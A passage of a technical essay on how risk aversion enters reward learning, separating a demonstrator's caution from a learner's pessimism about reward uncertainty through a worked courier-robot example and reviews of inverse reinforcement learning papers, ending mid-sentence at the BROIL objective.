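# Counting caution twice: risk-averse human models and risk-averse reward learners

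## Where caution enters a system that learns from people

Reward inference means using a person's choices to work out what they value. The result is a reward function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person likes better. Engineers use reward inference when they cannot write such a rule themselves. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats an example from earlier work, in which nobody has a good formula for how well a robot has scrambled an egg, but many people can show the robot how to do it. The main family of methods is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off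 traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Caution can enter a system that learns from people at two points. First, people often choose cautiously, so the designer can build risk aversion into the assumptions about the person. A driver who never takes the mountain road may dislike it, or may like it well enough on average but fear the occasional icy day. Second, the designer can make the system itself act conservatively, because a handful of trips leaves it unsure what the driver wants. Each kind of caution is sensible alone, but problems arise when a system has both and the designer loses track of which is which.

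### From choices to actions

The person whose choices the system observes is the demonstrator. The choices may be demonstrations in the literal sense, such as driving a route, or answers to questions of the form "would you rather have A or B?". To get from choices to values the learner needs a human model, an assumption about how the demonstrator turns values into choices. The usual one allows for noise. If the demonstrator can pick A or B, the probability of picking A is

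$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V(A)/\tau}}{e^{V(A)/\tau} + e^{V(B)/\tau}}$$

where $V$ is the value the demonstrator puts on an option and $\tau$ sets the noise. With a small $\tau$ the demonstrator nearly always takes the better option, and with a very large one the choice is close to a coin flip.

Attitudes to risk are part of $V$. If option A has several possible outcomes, $V(A)$ must summarize them in one number, by default their probability-weighted average. A person who chose by that average would be risk-neutral, while a risk-averse human model uses a number lower than the average. The choice matters because modeling the human accurately is instrumental in learning the right reward function, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes, following earlier work.

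In this formula, only the difference between $V(A)$ and $V(B)$ affects the probability, so adding 100 to both leaves behaviour unchanged. An observer can therefore infer from choices how much better one option is than another, but not the value of either one alone, so someone has to set a zero point by convention.

Suppose the learner has a list of candidate reward functions. For each candidate, it uses the human model to compute how probable the observed choices would be if that candidate were right, then multiplies this by the probability it gave the candidate beforehand. It rescales these products to add up to one. The results are the posterior, which is the set of probabilities the learner gives to the candidates after seeing the choices. A planner then uses the posterior to choose actions.

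Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, built the whole pipeline for a simulated ground robot that learns from demonstrated paths how much reward each kind of terrain deserves. The human model is the noisy kind just described and includes no risk aversion. The system computes a posterior over a finite list of possible terrain weights and measures its spread for each terrain. A terrain gets its average weight if the spread is below a threshold, and the lowest weight on the list otherwise. The robot therefore treats terrain that the demonstrator never crossed as the worst there is. In a village of grass, asphalt and mud, the robot avoided the dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios and took less risk than the rival methods in all three.

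This design puts the caution into the reward weights themselves, before any planning starts. Someone who inspects the finished weights and sees a low number for mud cannot tell from that number whether the demonstrator disliked mud or never encountered it.

Other researchers put caution in the model of the human. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) assume that the demonstrator judges uncertain costs by some cautious rule, and they infer both the rule and the costs. They tested this on ten people in a driving simulator, who each followed an erratic lead car as closely as possible without hitting it. About a minute of data per person was enough to mimic styles that ranged from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral.

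Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the posterior over reward functions to choose behaviour that performs well even under the least favourable ones. They do not try to match the demonstrator's attitude to risk. They argue that a car should treat an unfamiliar object in the road as a hazard, whereas a vacuuming robot can be less cautious about an unfamiliar floor pattern. They regard learning from risk-averse experts as a different problem and saw no obvious way to apply its methods to their own. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, noting that making a robot's planner risk-aware does not model the risk sensitivity of the people whose preferences it learns. A single system could combine a risk-aware planner with a model of human risk sensitivity.

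### Outcome risk and reward uncertainty

The two kinds of caution respond to two kinds of uncertainty. Outcome risk, or aleatoric uncertainty, is chance in the world itself, which remains even for someone who knows exactly what everything is worth. Reward uncertainty is the learner's ignorance of what the demonstrator values. It is a kind of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, and more evidence can reduce it.

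Both definitions need qualifying. What counts as chance depends on the model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that a richer model, which tracks more of the situation, can make apparent noise predictable. Delays at a loading bay, for example, look random until somebody notices the lorry timetable. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) objects to defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that shrinks with data, because some ignorance survives any amount of data from one source but disappears with a single observation from another. If the training ground for Ellis and colleagues' robot has no water in it, a thousand more demonstrations there will leave the value of water as uncertain as before.

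*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses a small driving task to show how much caution about bad outcomes can differ from caution about errors in estimates. A short route crosses three hazardous cells of a map. On average it beats the long, safe detour, but about 27% of drives along it end in a crash. The agent must plan from a fixed set of past observations, in which the hazardous cells may appear only a few times. An agent that maximises the average always takes the short route. A second agent concentrates on the worst outcomes but trusts its best estimate of the crash probability. If the data happen to contain no crash, that estimate is zero, so the second agent sees no bad outcomes to avoid and takes the short route too. Only an agent that also allows for error in the estimate never crashes, however few observations it has.

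This is a good case for having both kinds of caution, but a narrower one than it may seem. The agent's ignorance in the task is about how often crashes happen, not about a demonstrator's values. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) also combines aversion to chance with aversion to ignorance in one objective, and there too the ignorance is about how the world behaves. In Löhr and colleagues' task, an agent focused on the worst outcomes should also take the detour even when it knows the true crash probability. Both kinds of caution favor the same choice throughout, so the task could hardly have been used to detect an agent with too much of them.

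### Putting a number on caution

A risk measure is a rule that turns a spread of possible results into one number. For a cautious agent, that number is usually below the average result. This field mostly uses two risk measures.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst share of results. For the worst 10% of a result $X$ where more is better,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{10\%}(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le q_{10\%}\right]$$

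where $q_{10\%}$ is the level that $X$ falls below one time in ten. When $X$ follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the calculation is short. Norton, Khokhlov and Uryasev (2018), in *Calculating CVaR and bPOE for Common Probability Distributions*, give the recipe: take the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off, divide by the share, and multiply by the standard deviation. The cut-off for the worst 10% lies 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, the curve has height 0.1755 there, and dividing by 0.1 gives 1.755. So CVaR at the worst 10% is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations. The multiplier belongs to the bell curve. If losses follow an exponential distribution, with its one long tail on the bad side, Norton and colleagues' formulas put the average of the worst 10% at 2.303 standard deviations from the mean.

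Papers define the level of CVaR in opposite ways. Singh and colleagues and Löhr and colleagues use it for the size of the tail, so level 1 means the average over all outcomes. Brown and colleagues and Norton and colleagues use it for the share of outcomes outside the tail, so 0.9 means the worst 10%. Papers also differ on whether bad results are low rewards or high losses. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses low rewards and warns readers that others do not.

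| Work | Bad results are | Level for the worst 10% | Level for the plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | high costs | 0.1 | 1 |
| Löhr and colleagues | high losses | 0.1 | 1 |
| Brown and colleagues | low rewards | 0.9 | 0 |
| Norton and colleagues | high losses | 0.9 | 0 |
| *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* | low rewards | 0.9 | 0 |

A reader who mistakes CVaR "level 0.9" for the size of the tail will average the worst 90% of results instead of the worst 10%. For a normal distribution, that subtracts about 0.195 standard deviations from the mean instead of the intended 1.755. Stating the share avoids this confusion, because "worst 10%" can only mean the average of the worst tenth of results. At 100%, CVaR is the plain average.

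CVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means that it obeys four axioms. For results where more is better they run as follows:

- An option that does at least as well as another whatever happens never gets the lower score.
- Adding a sure amount to an option raises its score by exactly that amount.
- Doubling all the stakes doubles the score.
- Two gambles held together score at least as well as the sum of their separate scores, since one may come good when the other fails.

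Any measure that satisfies all four is equal to a worst-case average over some set of probability distributions.

Entropic risk works differently. Its formula is

$$\rho_\beta(X) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta X}\right]$$

The exponential gives bad results more than proportional weight, and the logarithm converts the answer back into the units of $X$. As Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) explain in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, the idea comes from expected utility theory, where $\rho_\beta(X)$ is the sure amount that a person with an exponential utility function would find exactly as good as the gamble. A larger positive $\beta$ means more caution, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the measure approaches the plain average. (Conventions for the sign of $\beta$ also vary; Bahrami and colleagues use positive values for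 risk aversion.) For a normal distribution, entropic risk equals the mean minus $\beta/2$ times the variance.

Entropic risk is not coherent, because coherence requires the amount subtracted for risk to double when the stakes double. For a normally distributed gamble, doubling the stakes doubles the amount that CVaR subtracts but quadruples the amount that entropic risk subtracts. Singh and colleagues consider this sort of behaviour a weakness in a model of people, because mild caution about moderate costs turns into implausibly extreme caution about large ones. Planners still like entropic risk, and Hau and colleagues value it because applying it in stages gives the same number as applying it once to the whole. This property, which CVaR lacks, is useful for a robot that has to plan step by step.

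### The courier's shortcut

A delivery robot is learning its round from a human courier. At one corner the courier can stay on the main road or cut through a yard, and the robot has to learn which to do. If the main road is worth 0, the shortcut is worth 10 on average, in arbitrary units of value to the courier. On some days a forklift blocks the yard, so the value of a single trip through it varies, with a standard deviation of 3. This variation is the outcome risk, and it would not shrink even if the robot knew exactly what the courier values.

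The robot, though, has seen a limited number of trips and does not know exactly how the courier weighs time saved against jolted parcels. Its uncertainty about the shortcut's average value, called the reward uncertainty, has a standard deviation of 4. All the spreads are normal, and CVaR always uses the worst 10% of the distribution, whose average lies 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. This set-up simplifies reality. Different weights for time and parcels would also change the outcome spread, and real yards produce rare, large accidents that a normal distribution describes poorly. The simplifications let anyone check the size of each piece of caution.

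A courier who dislikes surprises will act as though the shortcut were worth less than 10. The human penalty is how much this risk aversion lowers the value of the risky option, and it depends on the 3. An observer who reads the courier's choices without correcting for risk aversion recovers the lowered value, called the revealed value. The learner's penalty, also known as pessimism, is the amount the robot subtracts because of its own uncertainty, and it depends on the 4. Double-counting means penalizing the same uncertainty twice, once through the human model or the learned reward and once through the learner's penalty. Applying both penalties to one shortcut is not in itself double-counting, because the 3 and the 4 measure different things.

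The robot can go wrong in three ways. It can add one penalty to the other and become so cautious that it gives up a shortcut worth taking. It can attribute its own caution to the courier, and so record a gap in its knowledge as something the courier dislikes. Or the robot or its designer can mistake a warning that comes from missing data for the courier's nervousness and discount it, which can hide a real danger.

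## What reward inference does with a risk-averse demonstrator

Suppose the courier judges each option by the average of its worst 10% of results. The human penalty is then 1.755 × 3 = 5.27, and the courier acts as if the shortcut were worth 4.73 instead of 10. The main road has no outcome risk in this example, so its value stays at 0. The courier still prefers the shortcut, but less strongly than a risk-neutral person would.

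The robot can infer the weaker preference from how often the courier cuts through the yard. Under the noisy choice formula with τ = 5, a risk-neutral courier would take the shortcut on about 88% of trips, but this courier takes it on about 72%. A robot that knows τ can invert the formula to get a preference strength of 4.73. How it interprets that number depends on its human model.

### A learner that assumes risk neutrality

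Most reward inference methods assume a risk-neutral demonstrator. Lazzati and Metelli (2024) point out in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that these methods capture a person's attitude to risk only indirectly, through the reward function. In the courier's case, the robot takes 4.73 to be the average value of the shortcut. This does no harm while the yard stays as it is, because the robot ranks the two routes as the courier does.

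The robot's inferred reward leads to a bad choice once the yard changes. Suppose the depot puts the forklift on a timetable, so that every trip has the same small delay instead of one that varies from day to day. The shortcut's average value is still 10, but its standard deviation is now 0, so the courier values it at 10. The robot's reward function still assigns it 4.73, with no record that the missing 5.27 was due to the forklift. If a side street opens that is worth a sure 7, the robot will take it, whereas the courier would take the yard, and the robot loses 3 on every trip.

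The same mistake can also make the robot reckless. If the yard gets busier and the standard deviation doubles to 6 with the same average, the human penalty becomes 10.53. The courier now values the shortcut at −0.53 and goes back to the main road, while the robot still uses the old value of 4.73 and drives into the yard. A learner that ignores risk aversion is therefore too cautious when the risk has fallen, and takes too much risk when it has risen.

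In July 2026 Tung and colleagues tested a mismatch of this kind with a simulated robot that moves among pedestrians. The robot could choose among seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left, and the team simulated each action 50 times per scene to get its spread of outcomes. They described each outcome by five features: distance from pedestrians, how far pedestrians had to swerve, progress towards the goal, smoothness of the path, and collisions. Artificial teachers then chose between pairs of actions. Some chose by average value (expected utility). Others followed cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which losses weigh more than equal gains and rare events weigh more than their probability warrants. One version used standard published parameters, which make a loss count 2.25 times as much as a gain, and a stronger version made it count 3 times as much.

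The team trained two learners on the answers. The expected-utility learner assumed that the teacher chose by averages, while the prospect-theory learner estimated the prospect-theory parameters together with the reward weights. The team measured regret on new scenes, which is the value the robot loses by following the learned model's choice instead of the choice the teacher would make. Over five random seeds, the expected-utility learner had lower regret when the teacher chose by averages, since the other learner used data to estimate parameters it did not need. With the prospect-theory teachers, the prospect-theory learner had much lower regret. It kept improving as answers came in, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed at a higher level.

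Tung and colleagues suggest that the expected-utility learner includes the teacher's sensitivity to risk in the reward it infers. That is very likely right, though regret compares choices and does not measure how far the learned weights are from the true ones. The study had no human subjects, and in each case the better learner was the one built on the same formula as the teacher. The experiment therefore tests how much a wrong human model worsens the learner's choices, and gives little evidence about whether prospect theory is the right model of people.

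### A preference to honour or a bias to correct

A learner with the right human model adds the 5.27 penalty back and recovers 10. It then has to decide whether to apply the penalty again when it plans. If it plans with 10, it gets the courier the best results on average. If it subtracts the penalty again, it is back at 4.73 and chooses as the courier would. It prefers the shortcut to the main road with either value, but if the alternative is the side street, with its sure 7, it takes the shortcut when it plans with 10 and the side street when it plans with 4.73.

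One position is that risk aversion is part of what the courier wants, so the robot should honour it. Lazzati and Metelli define a good imitator as one that does well by both the expert's reward and the expert's attitude to risk. They can appeal to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, which allows a perfectly rational person to prefer a smaller sure gain to a gamble with a larger average gain. The courier's attitude to risk also matters because the courier has to face the customer if the parcel breaks.

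The other position is that the courier's caution is an error that a helpful robot would not copy. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) describe risk aversion as a cognitive bias in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. They asked 30 people whether they would stop or accelerate at a yellow light, with a $500 ticket for running a red light and a fine for returning a rental car late. Most chose to stop, even when the light turned red only 5% of the time and accelerating was better on average. In another task, people stacked cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned a sure 20 points, while an unstable one earned 105 points but fell 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most of the 50 online participants chose the stable tower. The ten people in the laboratory chose it in 75% of trials, and a post by the Stanford AI Lab gives 84% for the preliminary studies.

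The usual noisy human model cannot account for such a majority. At any noise level, it gives the option with the higher average at least a 50% chance of being chosen. Kwon and colleagues therefore have good evidence that people are risk-averse around robots, but much weaker evidence that people are wrong to be. Someone who gives up one point on average to avoid an 80% chance of getting nothing has not obviously made a mistake, and when the averages were far apart, people picked the better option in 93% of trials.

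Kwon and colleagues did not need to decide whether a person's caution was wise or foolish, because their robot only had to predict which cup the person would reach for. The prediction has to include the caution either way. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish descriptive models of how people choose from normative models of how they ought to choose. A descriptive model is enough for a robot that works around a person, but a robot that chooses on the person's behalf also needs a way to determine which parts of the description to act on.

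*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) considers whether an AI agent that makes decisions for a risk-averse user should be risk-averse too. It starts from the intuition that the agent should be, but argues that it is unclear whether this is correct. It argues that the answer depends on what alignment is supposed to achieve, what risk attitudes are and why they matter to people, how the agent relates to the user, and how agents are built and perform.

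Whether a robot should correct the courier's caution depends on what the courier is worried about. Suppose the courier makes 250 trips a year, with independent delays. The average over a year then has a standard deviation of only 3/√250, or 0.19, and even the worst 10% of years average 9.67 per trip. A courier who applies the worst-10% rule to each trip separately will take the sure 7 every day and finish almost every year about 3 units per trip worse off. If the courier would regret the habit after seeing this calculation, a robot that corrects it helps the courier. But the penalty should stay if blocked days come in long runs, because the calculation then fails, or if one very late delivery is enough to lose a customer, because the calculation doesn't address that worry.

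The problem is easier if the courier only overestimates how often the forklift blocks the yard. A robot with better records can then use the true frequency without overriding anything the courier wants. But a mistaken belief and a real dislike of risk can produce the same choices. In Kwon and colleagues' fitted model for the yellow light, drivers overestimate the chance of red, though in some versions the researchers had told them the exact figure. It is hard to say whether those drivers misjudged the probability or understood it and disliked the gamble.

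### Why a wrong penalty can go unnoticed

So far the robot has either ignored the human penalty or known it exactly. In practice it will have an estimate. If it uses that estimate both to interpret the courier's choices and to plan, an error in the estimate may have no effect.

Write $\mu$ for the average value of the shortcut, $\sigma$ for the spread of outcomes where the robot watched the courier, and $c$ for the number of standard deviations that the courier subtracts, here 1.755. The revealed value is

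$$v = \mu - c\sigma$$

The robot assumes some other number $\hat{c}$ and infers an average of

$$\hat{\mu} = v + \hat{c}\sigma$$

Now it plans in a place where the spread is $\sigma'$ and the average is the same, and it subtracts the penalty it believes in. The value it uses is

$$\hat{\mu} - \hat{c}\sigma' = \mu - c\sigma + \hat{c}(\sigma - \sigma')$$

The courier would use $\mu - c\sigma'$. Subtracting one from the other gives the robot's error:

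$$(\hat{c} - c)(\sigma - \sigma')$$

If the spread has not changed, the second bracket is zero, so the assumed penalty cancels, however wrong it was. The error appears only when the robot moves to a setting with more or less outcome risk, and it grows with the size of the change. The table applies this to the courier under four assumptions about which share of results the courier looks at.

| Robot assumes the courier judges by | Inferred average | Value used at spread 0 | Value used at spread 3 | Value used at spread 6 |
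|---|---|---|---|---|
| the plain average | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.73 | 4.73 |
| the worst 50% | 7.13 | 7.13 | 4.73 | 2.34 |
| the worst 10% (correct) | 10.00 | 10.00 | 4.73 | −0.53 |
| the worst 1% | 12.73 | 12.73 | 4.73 | −3.26 |

All four robots behave identically at a spread of 3, where they learned. In the last row, where the yard is safe, the robot that assumes the most timid courier is the boldest of the four. It attributes the courier's lukewarm choices to a great deal of fear, so it has to assume that the shortcut would be very attractive without the risk. It would turn down a sure 12 for a yard worth 10.

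The error cancels only if the robot reapplies the penalty when it plans. A robot built to correct the courier's caution plans with the inferred average instead, so its error is $(\hat{c} - c)\sigma$ even in the yard where it learned. With the worst-1% assumption, it would value that yard at 12.73 instead of 10. A designer who regards risk aversion as a bias therefore needs an accurate estimate of it from the start, while one who wants to preserve it can use a poor estimate until the surroundings change.

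A robot whose risk penalty is correct at the original spread can still choose wrongly at another spread if its formula is wrong. Suppose the robot uses entropic risk with β = 1.17. At a spread of 3, its penalty is 5.27, the same as the courier's, and it correctly infers an average of 10. But the entropic penalty grows with the variance, so doubling the spread to 6 quadruples the robot's penalty to 21.06, while the courier's only doubles to 10.53. The robot then values the shortcut at −11.06 instead of −0.53. If the main road were closed and the only alternative were a detour worth −5, the robot would take the detour and the courier would take the shortcut.

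The derivation assumes that adding a sure amount to an option raises its value by exactly that amount. This holds for CVaR and entropic risk. It does not hold for prospect theory, which measures outcomes from a reference point, but a looser version of the result still applies. If a human model reproduces someone's choices in one setting, a planner that reuses the model in that setting will reproduce those choices too, even if the model has not correctly separated the person's values from their caution.

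Lazzati and Metelli prove something similar for decisions that unfold over several steps. They assume the reward function is known and represent the demonstrator's attitude to risk with a utility function, which converts total reward into value. They construct pairs of environments that differ only in the probabilities of what happens next, and other pairs that differ only in the rewards. In one environment of each pair, two utility functions explain the demonstrations equally well, so a learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which is right. In the other environment, the two functions have no optimal behaviour in common.

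The same problem affects methods in which the designer fixes the risk measure beforehand. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Zhao and Wu, 2025) treats the reward as a random quantity and learns its whole distribution, whereas ordinary methods reduce it to an average. This is useful here because a robot cannot work out any penalty without knowing the spread of 3. However, the attitude to risk is an input to the method. The main experiments hold it fixed within each run, by default as CVaR with a risk parameter of 0.05, mainly to learn the reward distribution reliably. Good performance in the environment that supplied the demonstrations would not show that such a setting matches the demonstrator's own attitude.

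Watching the courier in different yards does help. If two yards are both worth 10 on average, but one has a spread of 3 and the other a spread of 6, the revealed values will be 4.73 and −0.53. The difference is 5.27 for 3 extra units of spread. If the robot knows that the averages are equal, it can infer that $c$ = 1.755 without assuming where the courier's cutoff is. Lazzati and Metelli show that a learner who saw all the optimal behaviour under every possible set of probabilities and rewards could identify the utility function exactly. Nobody will have that much data, but the result indicates which kind of data to look for. Rawat and Rust mention a related proof from 2022 that if the demonstration environments differ enough in how actions lead to outcomes, a learned reward can transfer to new environments even when the demonstrations do not fully determine it.

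People may not have a single $c$ to find. Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 lab members what they would do at each point of a five-step game with money as the reward, and 10 of them made their choice depend on how much they had already collected. Someone who already has €1,000 may choose a gamble on €150 or nothing over a sure €50, while someone who has nothing may prefer the sure €50. Similarly, the courier might risk the yard when ahead of schedule and avoid it when behind, and a robot that does not track the schedule would have trouble interpreting these choices. Ratliff and Mazumdar add that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose, so the human penalty can become a bonus when they face losses.

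### Estimating the attitude to risk from driving

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) presents an earlier version of the method that Singh and colleagues tested in the driving simulator. Both versions assume that the person follows some coherent risk measure, which takes the worst-case average over a set of distributions called the risk envelope. They estimate the person's attitude to risk by estimating this envelope, which can also represent the person's doubt about the true probabilities. An envelope that contains only the true distribution describes a risk-neutral person, and one that contains every distribution describes a person who always prepares for the worst.

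When the costs are known and each decision is a single step, the procedure is as follows.

1. Start with the largest possible envelope, which contains every distribution over the things that might happen.
2. Take one observed action and assume it was the best one available to the person. A linear program, a standard and fast type of optimisation, then gives an upper limit on how costly the action can have seemed.
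3. Remove every distribution under which the action's average cost is above that limit. If the person had taken such a distribution seriously, the action would have seemed worse than it can have done.
4. Repeat with the next action.

A driver who follows closely, for instance, cannot have been planning for a car ahead that is almost certain to brake, so the method rules out distributions that make braking almost certain. The estimated envelope can only shrink and always contains the true one, so the estimate errs towards too much risk aversion. In a simulated example with three possible disturbances, about 20 observations brought the estimate close to the true envelope. Singh and colleagues prove that, with unlimited observations across all situations and suitably well-behaved costs, the method predicts the person's actions exactly. This does not guarantee that the estimated envelope matches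 the person's own.

If the costs are also unknown, the equations contain products of a cost weight and a probability, which a linear program cannot handle. The researchers replace each product with a single new variable and solve for those variables. Because the weights and the probabilities each sum to one, summing the products over all events recovers the weights, and summing over all cost features recovers the probabilities. This separation is exact only if each variable equals its recovered weight times its recovered probability, which the linear program does not enforce.

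Driving also requires a model of planning over time. The follower prepares for the car ahead's next move without knowing what it will be, then reacts once it happens. In the reaction phase the move is known, so there is no outcome risk and the follower's attitude to risk has no effect. Majumdar and colleagues therefore learn the costs from that phase with ordinary IRL, then use the preparation phase to estimate the envelope. This is like the robot learning the courier's values on days when the yard is known to be clear. The later version by Singh and colleagues models drivers as looking two moves ahead, which makes the pruning procedure intractable. It instead searches for the cost weights and envelope that together make the observed driving most probable, allowing for noise in the choices.

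Each version had its own study with ten participants. In the 2017 study, participants used a joystick to drive behind a lead car whose speed was drawn at random from five settings every two seconds. The researchers fitted the risk-sensitive model to one minute of driving and tested it on another. They compared it with a risk-neutral model, which takes the average cost under the true probabilities. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the lead car better for eight of the ten participants, by up to about 30%.

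For one of the other two people it did far worse, with an average error of 11.6 against 5.6. That person's estimated envelope covered almost the entire set of possible distributions, and Majumdar and colleagues suspect that there was too little data. The procedure starts by assuming extreme caution and removes it piece by piece, so a person with too little data looks extremely cautious. It also cannot restore any caution it has removed. As they note, it cannot cope with a driver who changes from risk-averse to risk-neutral halfway through, and would go on treating that driver as risk-averse.

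Singh and colleagues used a realistic simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Every 1.5 seconds the lead car did nothing, accelerated or braked, each with probability 0.3, or changed lanes with probability 0.1. The drivers knew the four manoeuvres but not the probabilities. On 51 test segments per driver, the risk-sensitive model reduced the error in predicted following distance for all ten drivers, by 2.6% to 22.0%. For relative speed, the change in error ranged from a 0.3% increase to a 23.1% reduction. The mean reduction was about 11% on both measures. Predictions improved most for the drivers the model classed as most averse to risk or ambiguity.

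The most cautious driver stayed about six car lengths behind. The risk-sensitive model could explain this distance only with an envelope in which the lead car brakes with a probability of roughly 0.5 to 0.85, although the true probability was 0.3. Another driver, whom the model classed as risk-neutral, kept about three car lengths behind, and for that driver the risk-sensitive and risk-neutral models did equally well. The risk-sensitive model's largest errors for the cautious driver came when the cars were far apart and little was at stake. At one point when the cars were close, it assigned a probability of 0.89 to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model predicted that the gap would shrink further.

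The estimated cost weights give some idea of what the courier's 4.73 looks like in real data. The risk-neutral model represented one participant's caution as a different set of values, with two and a half times as much weight on getting too close as in the risk-sensitive model and only about a third as much on falling behind. For the most cautious driver, though, most of the weights were similar under both models, and the weight on getting too close was lower under the risk-neutral model. The risk-sensitive model also brought the largest improvement for this driver. Singh and colleagues conclude that adjusting the costs cannot reproduce every kind of caution, so a learner needs a separate account of risk.

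Their evidence supports this for prediction. It is weaker evidence that the method found the drivers' real values, because nobody knows what those were and the test minute used the same probabilities as the training minute. The cancellation result applies in those conditions, so a wrong split between cost and caution could still have predicted well. The gap between the cars did vary, which changed how much was at stake and must have helped somewhat in separating the two. A harder test would be to have the lead car brake much less often in the second minute and to tell the drivers so. Drivers who had kept their distance because they feared sudden braking should then close up, while those who simply dislike being near another car should stay where they are.

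## How a learner adds caution of its own

Suppose the robot has corrected for the courier's risk aversion and estimates the shortcut's average value at 10. It has seen only a few trips, so its uncertainty about that average has a standard deviation of 4. If it plans by averaging over its posterior, this uncertainty does not affect what it does, because maximising expected reward over many candidate reward functions gives the same plan as treating their average as the true reward function (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017, *Inverse Reward Design*). A designer who wants the robot to be more careful when it is uncertain has to add a rule for that.

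Under the worst-10% rule, the learner's penalty is 1.755 × 4 = 7.02, which leaves the shortcut at 2.98. That is more than the main road's 0 but less than the side street's certain 7, so the robot chooses the side street. It gives up 3 units per trip on average to protect itself against the roughly 23% chance that the shortcut is really worth less than 7. More evidence reduces the penalty. If the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of trips, the robot needs about five and a half times as many trips before it values the shortcut above the side street.

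A robot cannot calculate this penalty without a posterior, and many reward learners do not have one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) notes that the IRL systems that have reached real-world scale, including the one for Google Maps, generally learn a single best estimate. It presents a faster way to compute a posterior, which works even from raw images. It also criticises an earlier fast method that tied its reward estimates to a single guess about the best behaviour and so produced a posterior that was much too narrow. If that error shrank the courier robot's standard deviation from 4 to 1, its penalty would be only 1.76, and it would take the yard almost as readily as a robot with no caution, even though it was following a cautious rule.

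### A written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design deals with reward functions that an engineer writes by hand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well where she tests it. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never thought about, and her reward function gives no useful guidance.

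Their proposal is to treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. They assume that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the place she had in mind. If her true weights on the features of a path are $w^*$, the probability that she writes the weights $\tilde{w}$ is

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(k\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^* \cdot \phi(\xi)\right]\right)$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a path $\xi$, such as how much grass it crosses. The average is over the paths a robot would take in the training environment if it followed $\tilde{w}$, and $k$ sets how good Alice is at writing rewards. Since the training environment has no lava, changing the true weight on lava does not change this probability. The posterior therefore narrows down the weights on grass and dirt but leaves the weight on lava as uncertain as before.

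Calculating this posterior exactly takes a great deal of computing power, because it means comparing Alice's reward function with every other one she might have written. One approximation turns the problem back into IRL. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the written reward, treats this behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it $k$ times, and runs ordinary IRL on those demonstrations.

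To plan, the robot draws a set of reward functions from the posterior and picks the path that does best under the least favourable of them. In preliminary tests, choosing the least favourable function separately at each step worked better than choosing one for the whole path. A single function for the whole path had to give low reward to every kind of terrain at once, and the sample often contained no such function.

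The result of a worst-case rule like this depends on how many reward functions the robot draws. In the courier's case, the lowest of 10 draws from the robot's posterior would average 3.84, and the lowest of 1,000 would average −2.96. With the larger sample, the robot would typically abandon the shortcut for the main road, although it has learned nothing new about the courier. CVaR doesn't have this problem because it uses the worst 10% of draws, however large the sample is.

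Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. They counted the runs in which the robot touched lava. When the robot had a direct indicator for each type of terrain, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the written reward literally could drive through it. In another version, the robot had two sensors whose readings matched on all the training terrain but not on lava, which registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The cautious robot headed for the target that registered as a target on both sensors.

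A harder version had no lava indicator, and each terrain type produced a noisy reading of 50 numbers. The cautious robot did about as well as before when the written reward applied directly to these readings. All methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled each reading as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava and could confidently call it a target, and caution in the planner cannot help much when an earlier stage discards the uncertainty in this way.

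The experiment shows that the method can avoid an unforeseen danger, but not what the robot loses by being cautious. The only unfamiliar terrain was deadly and the score counted only lava, so a robot that never moved would have scored perfectly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot avoids whatever it is unsure about, including good things such as a giant pot of gold, and they expect that it will need to ask the designer follow-up questions.

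### Trading the average against the worst cases

Brown and colleagues looked for a compromise between ignoring reward uncertainty and planning for the worst. Their method, Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning (BROIL), chooses the plan $\pi$ that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\psi(\pi, R)\right] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}\left[\psi(\pi, R)\right]$$

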